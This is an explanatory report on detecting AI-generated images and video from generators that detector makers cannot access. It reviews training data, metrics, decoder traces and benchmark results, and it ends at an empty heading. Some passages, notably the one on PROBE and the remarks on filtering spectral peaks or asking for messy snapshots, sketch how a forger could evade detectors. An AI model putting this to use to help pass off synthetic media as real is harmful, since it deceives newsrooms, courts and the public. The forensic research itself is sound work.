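# Do detectors trained on public AI generators catch privately built ones?

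## What is a privately built generator, and how is detection measured?

A generator is a model that produces synthetic images, video, audio or text, and a detector is a classifier that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic. Newsrooms, courts and social media platforms have good reason to want detectors, because people are bad at spotting synthetic media unaided. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports the same 54% figure from a web experiment in which 165 people judged deliberately difficult pictures.

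Detectors learn from examples, and their makers can collect examples only from generators they can run or buy from, which are mostly models anyone can download. But a forger, whether a company, a state or a skilled individual, can build a generator and keep it private.

In *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate real clips from the output of Stable Video Diffusion, a downloadable video generator. One classifier used the appearance of the frames, another the motion between them, and another estimates of depth. Their model also detected clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with high accuracy, although its training data contained no Sora video. When the paper came out in June 2024, most outsiders could study only the Sora clips that people with access had chosen to publish, because OpenAI did not release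 Sora to the public until that December (*Simple Visual Artifact Detection in Sora-Generated Videos*, 2025).

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single generator whose owner was advertising it. Someone who builds a video model to deceive people will not publish sample clips under the model's name.

### The ladder of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted AI systems into six levels, from fully closed, through staged release, hosted access and access through a programming interface, to downloadable and fully open. Her scheme describes what a developer decides to let out. For detection, what matters is what the makers of a detector can get hold of, and four steps are enough:

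1. An open generator, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run.
2. A private fine-tune: somebody downloads an open generator, trains it further on their own material and keeps the result to themselves.
3. A closed generator, whose weights are secret but whose outputs the public can buy or request.
4. A model that somebody builds from scratch and never offers to anyone.

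In this report, a generator is privately built if detector makers have access to neither its weights nor its labelled outputs. This includes both private fine-tunes and private models built from scratch. Images from such a generator may be all over the internet, but detector makers can't use them as training examples if nobody outside knows where they came from.

Detector makers can generate as many images as they want with an open generator. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) downloaded 4,763 image models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and generated about 403 images with each, 1.9 million in all. They chose the prompts, using captions of real images from existing datasets, and saved the files without compression damage. Anyone with a model's weights can also study its components separately.

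Detector developers have no direct access to a private fine-tune, but the model it was adapted from is public. A large fraction of the models that Park and Owens collected were adaptations of one open image generator, Stable Diffusion. If a forger secretly adapts Stable Diffusion, a detector trained on that collection will already have trained on images from many other adaptations of it.

Companies with closed generators sell images on their own terms. Park and Owens gathered 15,000 images from 11 commercial models, most of them closed, which is under one percent of the number they got from downloadable models. They could save images from Adobe's Firefly only as JPEGs, a compressed format. For *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), researchers requested 2,700 images from OpenAI's image service, nine for each of 300 prompts, with no access to the model's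 internals. These numbers are plenty for a test, and a determined team with a budget could buy enough images to train a detector.

The developers of two image generators, GigaGAN and HDiT, published generated images but no trained model, so Park and Owens had to use those images and could not choose the prompts.

If a builder never offers its model to others, there may be no public samples from it. At the fully closed end of Solaiman's release gradient, even the system's existence is unknown outside a select group within the organisation. Developers that do show samples can choose flattering or harmless ones. Solaiman gives the example of releases that showed only animals or human silhouettes.

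A generator's level of access can also change, sometimes against its owner's wishes. Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened hosted access. Solaiman listed Google's Imagen as fully closed in early 2023, but by late 2024 Park and Owens were sampling Imagen 3. Whether a generator is private therefore depends on the date, and if a detector fails on a private model, the detector's developers may be able to get samples from that model a year later.

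### How a detector is trained, and on what

A detector learns from a set of real files and a set of synthetic ones. Park and Owens paired their 2.7 million synthetic images with 2.7 million real ones. They took a neural network that already handled images well and replaced its last layer with one that outputs the probability that an image is synthetic. During training, a program repeatedly compares that probability with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. The network learns to respond to whatever separates the two sets, which may be a trace (a statistical regularity that a generator leaves in its output) or an accident, such as one set having been compressed more heavily. Park and Owens randomly compressed, resized, cropped and rotated their training images to imitate what happens to files as they circulate.

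Many detectors are trained on much narrower data. *CoDA* (2026) follows earlier work in using a main training set of 350,000 images from a single generator, ProGAN, and as many real photographs.

ProGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Engineers train two networks against each other, one that turns random numbers into pictures and one that classifies pictures as real or generated. After training, they keep the first network, which produces an image in one pass by enlarging a small grid of numbers to full size.

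Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Some do this directly on pixels. Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, do it on a much smaller compressed version of the picture, and a separate network called the decoder then expands the result into pixels. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress pictures and restore them. Every picture from a latent diffusion model passes through its decoder, and people who fine-tune such a model usually leave the decoder unchanged. Flow-matching models, such as the recent open generator FLUX.2, also turn noise into a picture but are trained with a different objective.

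Autoregressive models build a picture by predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a language model writes text. A decoder then typically turns the pieces into pixels. Besides these families, *CoDA* tests on "unified" models, which handle text and images in one system. *GenSyn10* (2026), a set of test images from several generators, is based on the view that each family leaves fundamentally different artifacts. If so, there is little reason to expect a detector trained only on ProGAN to work on a latent diffusion model.

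### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a picture desk runs a detector on 1,000 images, of which 100 are synthetic. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged as synthetic | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Real images | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Some papers call it recall, or accuracy on fakes. The false-alarm rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of real items that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all items that it classifies correctly, here 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 items are real. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the true-positive rate with the share of real items that the detector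 doesn't flag. The desk's detector scores (40% + 95%) / 2 = 67.5%, and the one that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

None of these rates measures how often the desk's flags are wrong. Of the 85 images flagged, 45 are real. The false-alarm rate is only 5%, but most incoming pictures are genuine, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

Even balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a detector misses fakes or flags real images, so Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, reported accuracy on real and fake images separately. They trained 11 detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, a standard image network called ResNet-50, caught 98.1% of ProGAN's images. When tested on R3GAN, a newer GAN outside the training data, it correctly identified 95.1% of real photographs but caught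 only 2.0% of the fakes. Another detector, built on a general-purpose image model called CLIP, caught 91.9% of the fakes in a different set of GAN images but also flagged 52% of the real ones.

All the rates so far depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a file. AUC measures, without using a threshold, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.45 and 0.3, and three real pictures score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible fake-real pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89. Yet at the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector catches only one of the three fakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 would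 catch a second without adding false alarms, but knowing that requires labelled fakes from this generator.

The gap between ranking and accuracy can be large. Park and Owens trained one detector on RED140, an older collection of images from 140 generators, and tested it on the public version of their test set. Its average precision, another score that depends only on ranking, was 0.861, but its accuracy was only 56.5%. The detector scored most fakes above most real pictures, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Park and Owens also found that training on 1,000 models instead of 10 improved accuracy more than ranking, which suggests that variety in the training data helps set the threshold correctly.

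A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but outsiders cannot find it by trial for a privately built generator. They can still fix the false-alarm rate, because that takes only real photographs. *Déjà VAE* (2026) sets one threshold that lets through 95% of a pool of real pictures, then reports the true-positive rate for each generator at that threshold. It also checks the false-alarm rate on other real pictures that match each generator's output, because a threshold that suits one kind of photograph can work badly on another. A watermark, a hidden signal that the generator's operator puts into its output, avoids this difficulty because the operator can set the threshold to guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate, as *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) points out.

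Some commercial detectors return verdicts instead of scores, which complicates measurement. Epoch AI tested three text detectors, two of which sometimes answered "Mixed", and counted only "AI" verdicts as catches. Counting "Mixed" as a catch too could have raised the true-positive rate without any change to the detectors.

### Public generators as stand-ins

Testing a detector on a generator requires files known to come from that generator. For a private generator, only the builder has such files, so only the builder, or a third party the builder trusts with samples, can run the test. Everyone else approximates this test by leaving some public generators out of the detector's training data and testing on those. A generator absent from a detector's training data is called unseen, and nearly all published evidence concerns generators that are unseen and public.

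The 21 held-out models in Park and Owens's test set are of this kind. Eleven are commercial, and the developers of the other 10 had published the model or a set of its images. *REALIS* (2026), a curated image dataset, also keeps some generators out of training, and the detectors tuned on it did about as well on those as on the ones in training. On the validation images, mean AUC was 0.870 for held-out generators and 0.864 for the others. On the test images, it was 0.853 and 0.865. These figures could overestimate or underestimate how well the detectors would do on private generators.

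Tests on public generators could overstate how well a detector generalises, because these generators share parts. Two latent diffusion models with different names may use the same decoder, or close relatives of it, and a detector that responds to the decoder will seem to have generalised. *Déjà VAE* studied detection that relies on autoencoder traces and uses no generated images for training. For four versions of Stable Diffusion, the generator's own decoder separated its images from real photographs better than any of seven other autoencoders did. None of the autoencoders tested matched images collected from the web. If a builder trains a new decoder and keeps it private, detectors can't rely on a known decoder's traces, though other traces may remain.

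The builders' motives also differ. A company that sells pictures has little reason to care whether a detector flags them, while a forger can download the public detectors and adjust a private generator until its output passes. Research groups also compare their detector designs on the same few public test sets, so the designs they keep are partly the ones that happen to suit those sets.

Using closed commercial generators as a stand-in for private ones could also make detectors look worse than they would be against private ones. A private fine-tune of Stable Diffusion is probably closer to most detectors' training data than a new commercial model with an undisclosed design, so a poor result on the commercial model is weak evidence about the fine-tune. A small team building a generator from scratch may also use older methods and less computing power than the companies whose products fill the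 test sets, and so leave cruder traces. Some failures on closed generators may be caused by the file format and not the generator. The real photographs in training sets are mostly JPEGs, and Park and Owens saved their other synthetic images in a lossless format, so a detector that had learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity would miss Firefly's pictures because they were downloaded as JPEGs.

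## Why can a detector catch a generator it was never trained on?

A detector can catch an unseen generator only if the new images share some trace with the fakes it was trained on that real photographs lack. In the late 2010s researchers had little evidence that generators shared such traces, because classifiers trained on one GAN usually did badly on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) got a standard classifier to transfer far better in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half from ProGAN, and tested it on images from ten other generators. Its average precision, where 50% is guessing, was 99.6% on StyleGAN, 93.5% on CycleGAN and 84.5% on BigGAN. When StyleGAN2 appeared, the same detector scored 99.1% on it.

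The result depended on blurring and compressing some of the training images at random. Average precision on a generator called GauGAN was 67.0% without this step and 98.1% with half the training images blurred and half compressed, even though the test images were neither blurred nor compressed. Presumably the blurring made the detail most easily lost useless as a clue, so the network had to rely on patterns that survive blurring and that more generators share. The same treatment cut average precision on SAN, a program that sharpens low-resolution pictures, from 93.6% to 63.9%. SAN's output differs from a real photograph only in the finest detail, which blurring removes.

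### Ripples from upsampling

All eleven generators in that experiment build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers, a step called upsampling, and filtering the result.

A generator can double the length of a row of pixels by putting a zero after every value and then running a filter along the row to fill the gaps. A grey row in which every pixel has the value 10 becomes 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on. If the filter adds half of each neighbour to every pixel, each gap becomes 5 + 5 = 10 and the row is flat again. But the generator learns its filter weights from data, and nothing forces them to be exactly one half. With weights of 0.48, the gaps become 9.6 and the row alternates between 10 and 9.6. This ripple is too faint to see, but it repeats every two pixels across the picture. The next doubling stretches it to every four pixels and can add a new ripple.

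A Fourier transform splits a picture into regular waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and measures the strength of each. These strengths make up the picture's frequency spectrum, where a ripple that repeats exactly appears as an isolated peak. If a row has N values and spectrum X, inserting a zero after each value gives a row of 2N values whose spectrum at frequency k is X(k mod N). The original spectrum now appears twice, so the picture's broad shapes are copied among the fine stripes. The filter has to remove this copy, and a learned filter may leave some of it behind.

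Researchers make such patterns visible by subtracting a blurred version of each image, averaging the remainders across many images and taking the Fourier transform. Wang and colleagues found regular dots or lines for most of the generators they tested, but few for ProGAN and BigGAN. They trained their detector on ProGAN alone, so it can't have relied only on bright peaks, and probably also used weaker irregularities that similar layers leave behind.

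The patterns also differ between families of generators. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) found repeated patterns in the spectra of two GANs but not in those of two diffusion models, which looked more like the spectrum of real photographs. *Seeing What Matters* (2025), however, reports peaks along the diagonals of the spectrum for every video generator it examines, even autoregressive ones, and these peaks survive compression. Compression can mislead a detector that relies on the horizontal and vertical directions. A privately built video model will very probably upsample too, so a detector might catch it, but the builder could also look for the peaks and filter them out.

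### One decoder behind many generators

Latent diffusion models offer a more specific reason for transfer, because many of them share a decoder or use close relatives of one. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, used this to make training fakes without generating anything. The method, which I will call autoencoding, has four steps:

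1. Take a real photograph, x.
2. Run it through the autoencoder's other half, the encoder E, to get a compressed code. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 photograph becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, about a fiftieth of the original data.
3. Run that code through the decoder D. The result, D(E(x)), looks the same as the photograph but carries the decoder's traces.
4. Label the photograph real and the copy synthetic, and train a classifier on many such pairs.

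The photograph and its copy show the same scene at the same size and in the same colours, so the classifier has little to distinguish them by except the changes the decoder made. The method also skips the slow denoising process, so making the training fakes takes about a tenth of the compute.

A detector that recognizes the output of a decoder D also works on other models that use D, because a new prompt, a larger denoising network or a private fine-tune usually changes only the code that D receives. Rajan and colleagues trained detectors on 179,257 photographs and copies made with one early latent diffusion autoencoder. Their best detector correctly classified 99.8% of real photographs and caught more than 99% of the images from each of six sources, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and the commercial service Midjourney. Another of the six, Playground, has a denoising network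 with three times as many parameters as the early model. A detector trained on autoencoded copies caught 99.5% of Playground's images, while one trained in the usual way, on complete images from the early model, caught 82%.

The photographs used for training hardly matter. When the same researchers replaced them with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, the detector still caught at least 95% of unprocessed fakes from every source, though it also flagged about one in six real photographs.

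A private fine-tune is therefore the easiest private generator to catch, at least in principle. In *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on copies from Stable Diffusion 2.1's decoder and tested it on a Stable Diffusion 2 model that others had fine-tuned on satellite pictures. It was 96% to 99% accurate on four types of site. But a detector that relies on other features can lose accuracy on a fine-tune. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) used identical prompts, random seeds and settings to compare images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with images from Realistic Vision, a version fine-tuned to make more photographic pictures. Most of the detectors they tried did well on the original and much worse on the fine-tune.

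### What if the builder trains a new decoder?

How different a new decoder has to be to escape detection depends on the detector.

A picture that came out of a decoder barely changes when it goes through the same autoencoder again, while a real photograph changes more. *Déjà VAE* uses this difference as a test that needs no training, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the test caught 99% with the model's own decoder and 26% with a later version of that decoder. The developers of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, distribute two versions of its autoencoder whose weights differ only slightly. The test caught 7% of SDXL images with the version chosen in advance and 100% with the other, but that match was found only after the first version had failed. A private builder might defeat this test just by retraining the decoder for an afternoon.

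Trained classifiers tolerate a decoder mismatch better. When the training copies were made with Stable Diffusion 1's own decoder instead of that later version, detection of Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 rose by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The detector of Rajan and colleagues also caught nearly all images from Kandinsky, whose decoder has a different design. But it caught at most 25.9% of images from FLUX.1, an open generator that encodes images with 16 numbers at each position instead of four.

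In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) repeated the method with three decoders and 1,000 test images from each generator. The table gives the percentage of generated images each detector caught.

| Decoder behind the training copies | Stable Diffusion 2 images | SDXL images | FLUX images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 97.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| SDXL | 92.8 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
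| FLUX | 57.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 |

Transfer is uneven and works better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on copies from SDXL's decoder did well on Stable Diffusion 2, but one trained on copies from Stable Diffusion 2's decoder did not do well on SDXL. This result comes from one small replication, but later detectors have had similar trouble with FLUX. Cao and colleagues tested two detectors, BFree and DDA, both trained on photographs reconstructed with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their balanced accuracy was 65% and 78% on FLUX, compared with 88% to 98% on five other generators.

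Results on commercial generators show that detection can be much weaker outside the shared family. None of the eight autoencoders in *Déjà VAE* caught more than 8.5% of images from Adobe's Firefly when the real photographs were scaled down to match. None caught more than 44% of images from DALL·E 2 or GLIDE, two OpenAI models that generate pixels directly rather than through an autoencoder's decoder. But Stable Diffusion 2's decoder caught 91% of images from Midjourney v5. Midjourney has not published its design, so outsiders can't say why, but reusing a public decoder or a close relative of one would produce this result. Private builders may well reuse a public decoder too, because a good one is available for free.

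Better generators could weaken the method even where the decoder is known. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses detectors that reconstruct a picture with a complete diffusion model and measure the error. Suppose reconstruction moves a picture x to P(x), the nearest picture the model can make, and adds a random disturbance d. A generated picture is already one the model can make, so its error is |d|. A real photograph's error is |x − P(x) − d|. As the model improves, P(x) gets closer to x, and the two errors become hard to tell apart. The paper proposes reconstructing the picture a second time and subtracting the second error from the first, which cancels much of the disturbance. In its tests, this improved results by about 20% to 30% over the strongest competing detector.

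### Treating the unfamiliar as real

Transfer from ProGAN to other GANs did not extend to diffusion models, although it had looked like a general ability to recognise synthetic images. Ojha and colleagues found that a Wang-type detector caught 3.1% of images from a latent diffusion model, 4.7% from another diffusion model and 4.9% from an open copy of DALL·E, an early autoregressive generator. The detector correctly classified more than 99% of real photographs as real.

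They explain this by how the detector is trained. To separate ProGAN images from photographs, a network only has to label a picture synthetic when ProGAN's pattern is present and real when it is absent. It can do this without learning anything about photographs. They call the real class a "sink" because everything without the familiar pattern ends up there. This is a serious problem for catching private generators, because the detector labels a new kind of fake as real without warning, often as confidently as it labels a photograph.

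Their remedy was to classify pictures using features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, but not to detect fakes. They kept CLIP's weights frozen, used it to turn each picture into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. The training fakes still came from ProGAN alone. Accuracy on the diffusion and autoregressive generators was about 82%, compared with 53% to 58% for the older type of detector. When they trained all of CLIP's weights instead, accuracy on these generators fell to between 50% and 53%, so most of the gain came from freezing the weights.

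Neither approach has kept up with newer generators. Rajan and colleagues found that the ProGAN-trained CLIP detector caught 13% of Midjourney images and at most 24% from any of their sources. A version trained on latent diffusion images caught 69% to 92%, but it also flagged 46% of real photographs. Cao and colleagues retrained both designs on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across seven test collections, the Wang design averaged 63.4% balanced accuracy and the CLIP design 66.8%. On FLUX they scored 55.6% and 72.6%. More elaborate CLIP-based detectors, such as FatFormer, have the same problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports that FatFormer scored 98.2% accuracy on the older GAN-heavy test set but 76.7% on GenImage, a collection made mostly with diffusion models.

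CLIP detectors may respond to photographic style rather than to a generator's traces. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) compared detector scores with descriptions of style in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*. Pictures that scored as more synthetic tended to be cleaner, better composed and more polished, while those that scored as more real had messier lighting and framing. These cues work as long as generators produce glossy pictures, so a forger who asks for a badly framed phone snapshot would probably find it easier to avoid detection.

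The same study found that CLIP detectors had a mean average precision of 0.42 when transferring across families to the GAN-heavy set, which is worse than guessing. Ojha and colleagues had reported 97% for a similar transfer, from latent diffusion to GANs. Their diffusion images were older and less polished, so the later detectors most likely learned to treat polish as a sign that an image is synthetic, and old GAN images lack it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

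CLIP's features still reflect a picture's content after further training on fakes. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, measured how much more similar the features are for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. After training on one collection of face forgeries, this gap grew slightly on two unseen collections, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413. They argue that when traces are weak or unfamiliar, the detector relies on who or what the picture shows. Subtracting the main content directions from the features raised accuracy on synthetic images from 93.6% to 96.3%.

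### Clues that have nothing to do with the generator

Some detectors appear to transfer because real and generated images differ in the same accidental way in both the training and test data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Images from a privately built generator won't necessarily have that accidental difference, so the detector may miss them.

File format is the simplest case. Duan deliberately trained a detector on JPEG-compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. The detector caught every uncompressed fake but only 21% of the compressed ones, and it recognized only 27% of uncompressed real photographs as real, because it had learned to detect JPEG compression. GenImage has the same flaw by accident, since its real images are JPEGs and its fakes are stored in a lossless format.

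Image size can do the same. Rajan and colleagues examined a strong detector by Corvi and colleagues that was trained on fakes of 256 × 256 pixels and on photographs that were often larger. During training, random crops of the images were all resized to 256 pixels, which shrank many crops of photographs but never those of fakes. The detector came to associate shrinking with real pictures, so anyone could lower a fake's score by making it smaller.

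Even benchmarks that imitate the open web have this problem. In Chameleon, a popular collection of pictures from the internet, every real image is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. On Synthbuster, a set of images from nine generators, *Déjà VAE* matched the real photographs to the generated images in two ways, by shrinking and by cropping. Its detector was 4.4 points ahead of a rival with one method and 9.7 points behind with the other.

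Autoencoding removes most, but not all, of these shortcuts. If the original photographs were WebP files, the copies lack the marks of WebP compression, and the detector learns to associate those marks with real pictures. The copies are also slightly smoother than the originals, so the detector can learn to treat blur as a sign of a fake. The detector in *Déjà VAE* flagged 29.8% of degraded real photographs when its real training examples included no blurred photographs, and 5.0% when they did.

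Detectors can have more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of picture than with unseen generators. In figures collected in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, the detector SAFE had 88.4% accuracy on unseen generators but 58.6% on unfamiliar kinds of picture, and AIDE had 90.8% and 67.0%. A test that changes only the generator can therefore overstate how well a detector will do against a forger, who also chooses the subject.

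### Wider coverage without new generators

Adding more public generators to the training data helps, but several groups in 2026 tried to imitate unseen generators instead.

Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, invented "virtual generators" for video detection. These are formulas that produce plausible fine-grained traces belonging to no existing model. The formula is a two-dimensional autoregressive process, in which each value is a weighted sum of its neighbours plus noise:

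r(i, j) = Σ a(k, l) · r(i − k, j − l) + noise

Here r(i, j) is the fine detail at row i and column j, and each set of weights a gives a different virtual generator. The researchers chose weights to resemble traces that current video architectures could leave behind. They report that detectors trained with these traces transfer to new generators significantly better than detectors trained with ordinary data augmentation. The approach suits a private model that combines familiar parts in a new way. There is less reason to expect it to cover an architecture unlike any that informed the weights.

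PROBE, the method of Cao and colleagues, starts with a real generator and searches for the pictures that its detector misses. They add a small set of adjustable weights to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and train these to minimise

−log(1 − p) + λ · c

where p is the detector's probability that the picture is synthetic, c measures how far the picture has moved from the unmodified generator's output, and λ sets the balance. The first term pushes the generator towards fakes that pass as real, and the second keeps the pictures from falling apart. They then train the detector on these difficult fakes. A forger who stops before that last step has a recipe for evading a public detector.

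With a ResNet-50, PROBE raised average balanced accuracy on seven test collections from 63.5% to 78.1%. On five of them, PROBE gained 13.1 points, compared with 4.6 from adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images. The gains were mostly on generators related to Stable Diffusion. On Synthbuster, accuracy rose from 60% to 93% for SDXL and from 55% to 90% for DALL·E 3, which uses Stable Diffusion's code with a different decoder. It barely changed for DALL·E 2 and Firefly, staying at or below 49%. Exceptions included an autoregressive generator called Infinity, where accuracy rose from 55% to 88%. A larger detector built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, did well on Firefly both before and after PROBE, but reached only 67% on FLUX.

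Liu and colleagues extended autoencoding beyond latent diffusion. They sorted 21 generators by their last component and chose three types to imitate: a decoder for continuous codes, a decoder for the discrete tokens that autoregressive models produce, and a denoiser that works directly on pixels. For the denoiser, they added noise to a photograph and used the network to remove it. They picked 100 copies from each type, added 300 photographs and trained a detector built on DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. Its average accuracy across 22 test sets from unseen generators was 98.83%, including 98.0% on Firefly and 99.1% on Midjourney.

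I doubt that this fully holds up. If it did, a few hundred examples would cover most of what a private builder could assemble from known types of part. The detector scored 99% on FLUX, where the other detectors trained on Stable Diffusion's decoder did badly, but the FLUX test looks unusually easy. AIDE scored 98.5% on it but only 14% to 63% on each of the Synthbuster generators, and Cao and colleagues measured AIDE at 56.6% on a different set of FLUX images. The real pictures in the easy test came from an old photograph collection and the fakes were generated from unrelated captions, so the two groups probably differed in ways that had nothing to do with FLUX.

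On Synthbuster, a version of the detector trained only on copies from the pixel denoiser scored 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose last component is quite different. DINOv3 may pick up something common to all these networks. But Synthbuster's original photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide, far larger than any of its generated images, and a detector can exploit that difference. Running the same detector on size-matched photographs would show how much of the score comes from the generators' traces.

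## How well do detectors trained on open models catch closed ones?

Park and Owens trained a detector on as many open generators as they could collect. Their Community Forensics dataset covers 4,803 models, of which 4,763 are latent diffusion models from Hugging Face. They picked another 19 by hand to add other designs, including GANs, diffusion models that work directly on pixels and an autoregressive model. They kept the remaining 21 out of training and used them to test the detector.

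Eleven of the 21 models are commercial: two versions each of DALL·E, Midjourney, Firefly, Ideogram and FLUX.1, plus Google's Imagen 3. All of these except FLUX.1 are closed. On the 21 models and the real photographs paired with them, the best detector averaged 89.2% accuracy. Two detectors trained only on ProGAN did little better than guessing on the same images. The one by Wang and colleagues scored 51.3%, and the CLIP-based one by Ojha and colleagues scored 54.0%. A detector trained on GenImage, whose fakes come from eight generators, scored 81.8%.

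A handful of fairly recent generators therefore accounted for most of the difference. Thousands more added about seven points, three of which came from feeding the detector larger images. The GenImage detector also had a small advantage because Midjourney is one of the eight generators it was trained on.

### Many models or many kinds of model

Park and Owens isolated the effect of variety by training detectors on between 3 and 3,333 of the Hugging Face models while keeping the number of training images at 100,000. They repeated each setting with ten random selections of models. Performance rose steadily with the number of models and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. The gains were largest on GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, even though all the fake training images came from latent diffusion models. Hobbyists' variants of one model differ in subject matter and in how their makers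 resized and compressed the training pictures, so a detector that sees many variants probably can't rely on the quirks of any one.

The comparison mentioned earlier was between the 10 most downloaded models and 1,000 chosen at random. Training on the 1,000 gave better results at every training set size, and adding images beyond about 27,000 helped little. Someone building a detector on a small budget would do better to take a few dozen images from each of many models than thousands from a few.

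On the commercial models, training on the 19 hand-picked models worked about as well as training on the 4,763 latent diffusion models, with fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets worked better than training on either. Park and Owens chart the commercial results without giving percentages in the text, but the overall score of 89.2% implies a minimum. That score weights each model equally, except for one non-commercial model that counts twice because it has two versions, so commercial models supply 11 of the 22 scores. If the detector had been perfect on the other 11, it would have averaged 78.4% on the commercial ones. The real figure is probably somewhat higher.

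Commercial images also seem to resemble the detector's training images. Park and Owens used the detector's internal features to find the training images most similar to each test image. Of the commercial images that weren't matched to real photographs, most were matched to images from latent diffusion models and GANs. This is indirect evidence that the companies use designs similar to the public ones.

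These are good results for files taken straight from a generator, but Park and Owens write that the error rates are still too high for many critical uses. They do not intend the dataset to be used for training detectors that go directly into service.

### The same detector in other hands

An outside test of the same detector was less encouraging. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 released versions of 16 detectors on 12 image collections covering 291 generators. They did not retrain the detectors and left every threshold at 0.5, because most newsrooms and moderation teams use a detector as they download it. Community Forensics had the highest mean accuracy, at 75.0%, and the Wang detector had the lowest, at 37.5%.

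Averaged over all the detectors, accuracy was 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on FLUX.1-dev, 19% on Imagen 4 and 18% on Firefly v4.

Ren and colleagues define accuracy as the share of correct answers and describe their test sets as balanced between real and fake images. On a balanced set, a detector that called everything real would score 50%. To average 18%, the detectors would have had to get most of the real photographs wrong as well. The figures for single generators much more likely count only fakes, which would make them true-positive rates. Some scores for whole collections, such as the Ojha detector's 0.2% on one of them, look as if they were calculated this way too. If so, the benchmark measures how many fakes the detectors caught but gives little information about how many real photographs they flagged, and 50% is no longer the baseline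 for guessing.

The fixed threshold probably accounts for some of the misses, because Ren and colleagues found several cases in which a detector had an AUC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50% on the same collection.

The averages also include detectors poorly suited to recent images. Versions of the AIDE detector differ only in their training data, yet on a collection with images from 46 generators, the one trained on GenImage caught 53.5% of the fakes and the one trained on ProGAN caught 4.7%. Ren and colleagues report that a few detectors were nearly perfect on many recent generators while others failed almost completely, so an average of 20% describes neither group. Community Forensics scored 71% on the 46-generator collection, but only 35% to 42% on the newest commercial generators.

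Ren and colleagues' exact numbers may be unreliable. They call Community Forensics an ensemble of five models, but it is a single network trained on images from thousands of generators. They also list the Ojha detector under frequency analysis, although it classifies CLIP features. They give the mean accuracy of Community Forensics as both 75.0% and 78.0%, while the scores they list for its original version on the 12 collections average 81%. On test images from the Community Forensics dataset itself, they measured 50.0% for the original version, where Park and Owens had measured 89% to 91%. The two teams may have used different images, and resizing could have removed some fine detail, but a gap of about 40 points is still hard to explain.

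Four of the ten researchers, including the lead author, list an affiliation with Scam.ai, a detection company that stands to gain if readers conclude that free detectors don't work. But the detectors and image collections are public, so others can repeat the test.

Most free detectors, used as released, miss many or most images from generators newer than their training data, and broader training data helps. This general pattern is still credible because other groups have found it with their own code. For instance, the detectors that Cao and colleagues retrained also had trouble with FLUX. Rankings of detectors are less dependable. The detector SAFE scored 99.8% on GenImage and 9.2% on Synthbuster, so a buyer who consulted only one of these collections would misjudge it.

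The benchmark gives little evidence that detectors fail because a generator is closed. FLUX.1-dev, whose weights anyone can download, is among the hardest generators on the list to detect.

### Fakes from unknown generators

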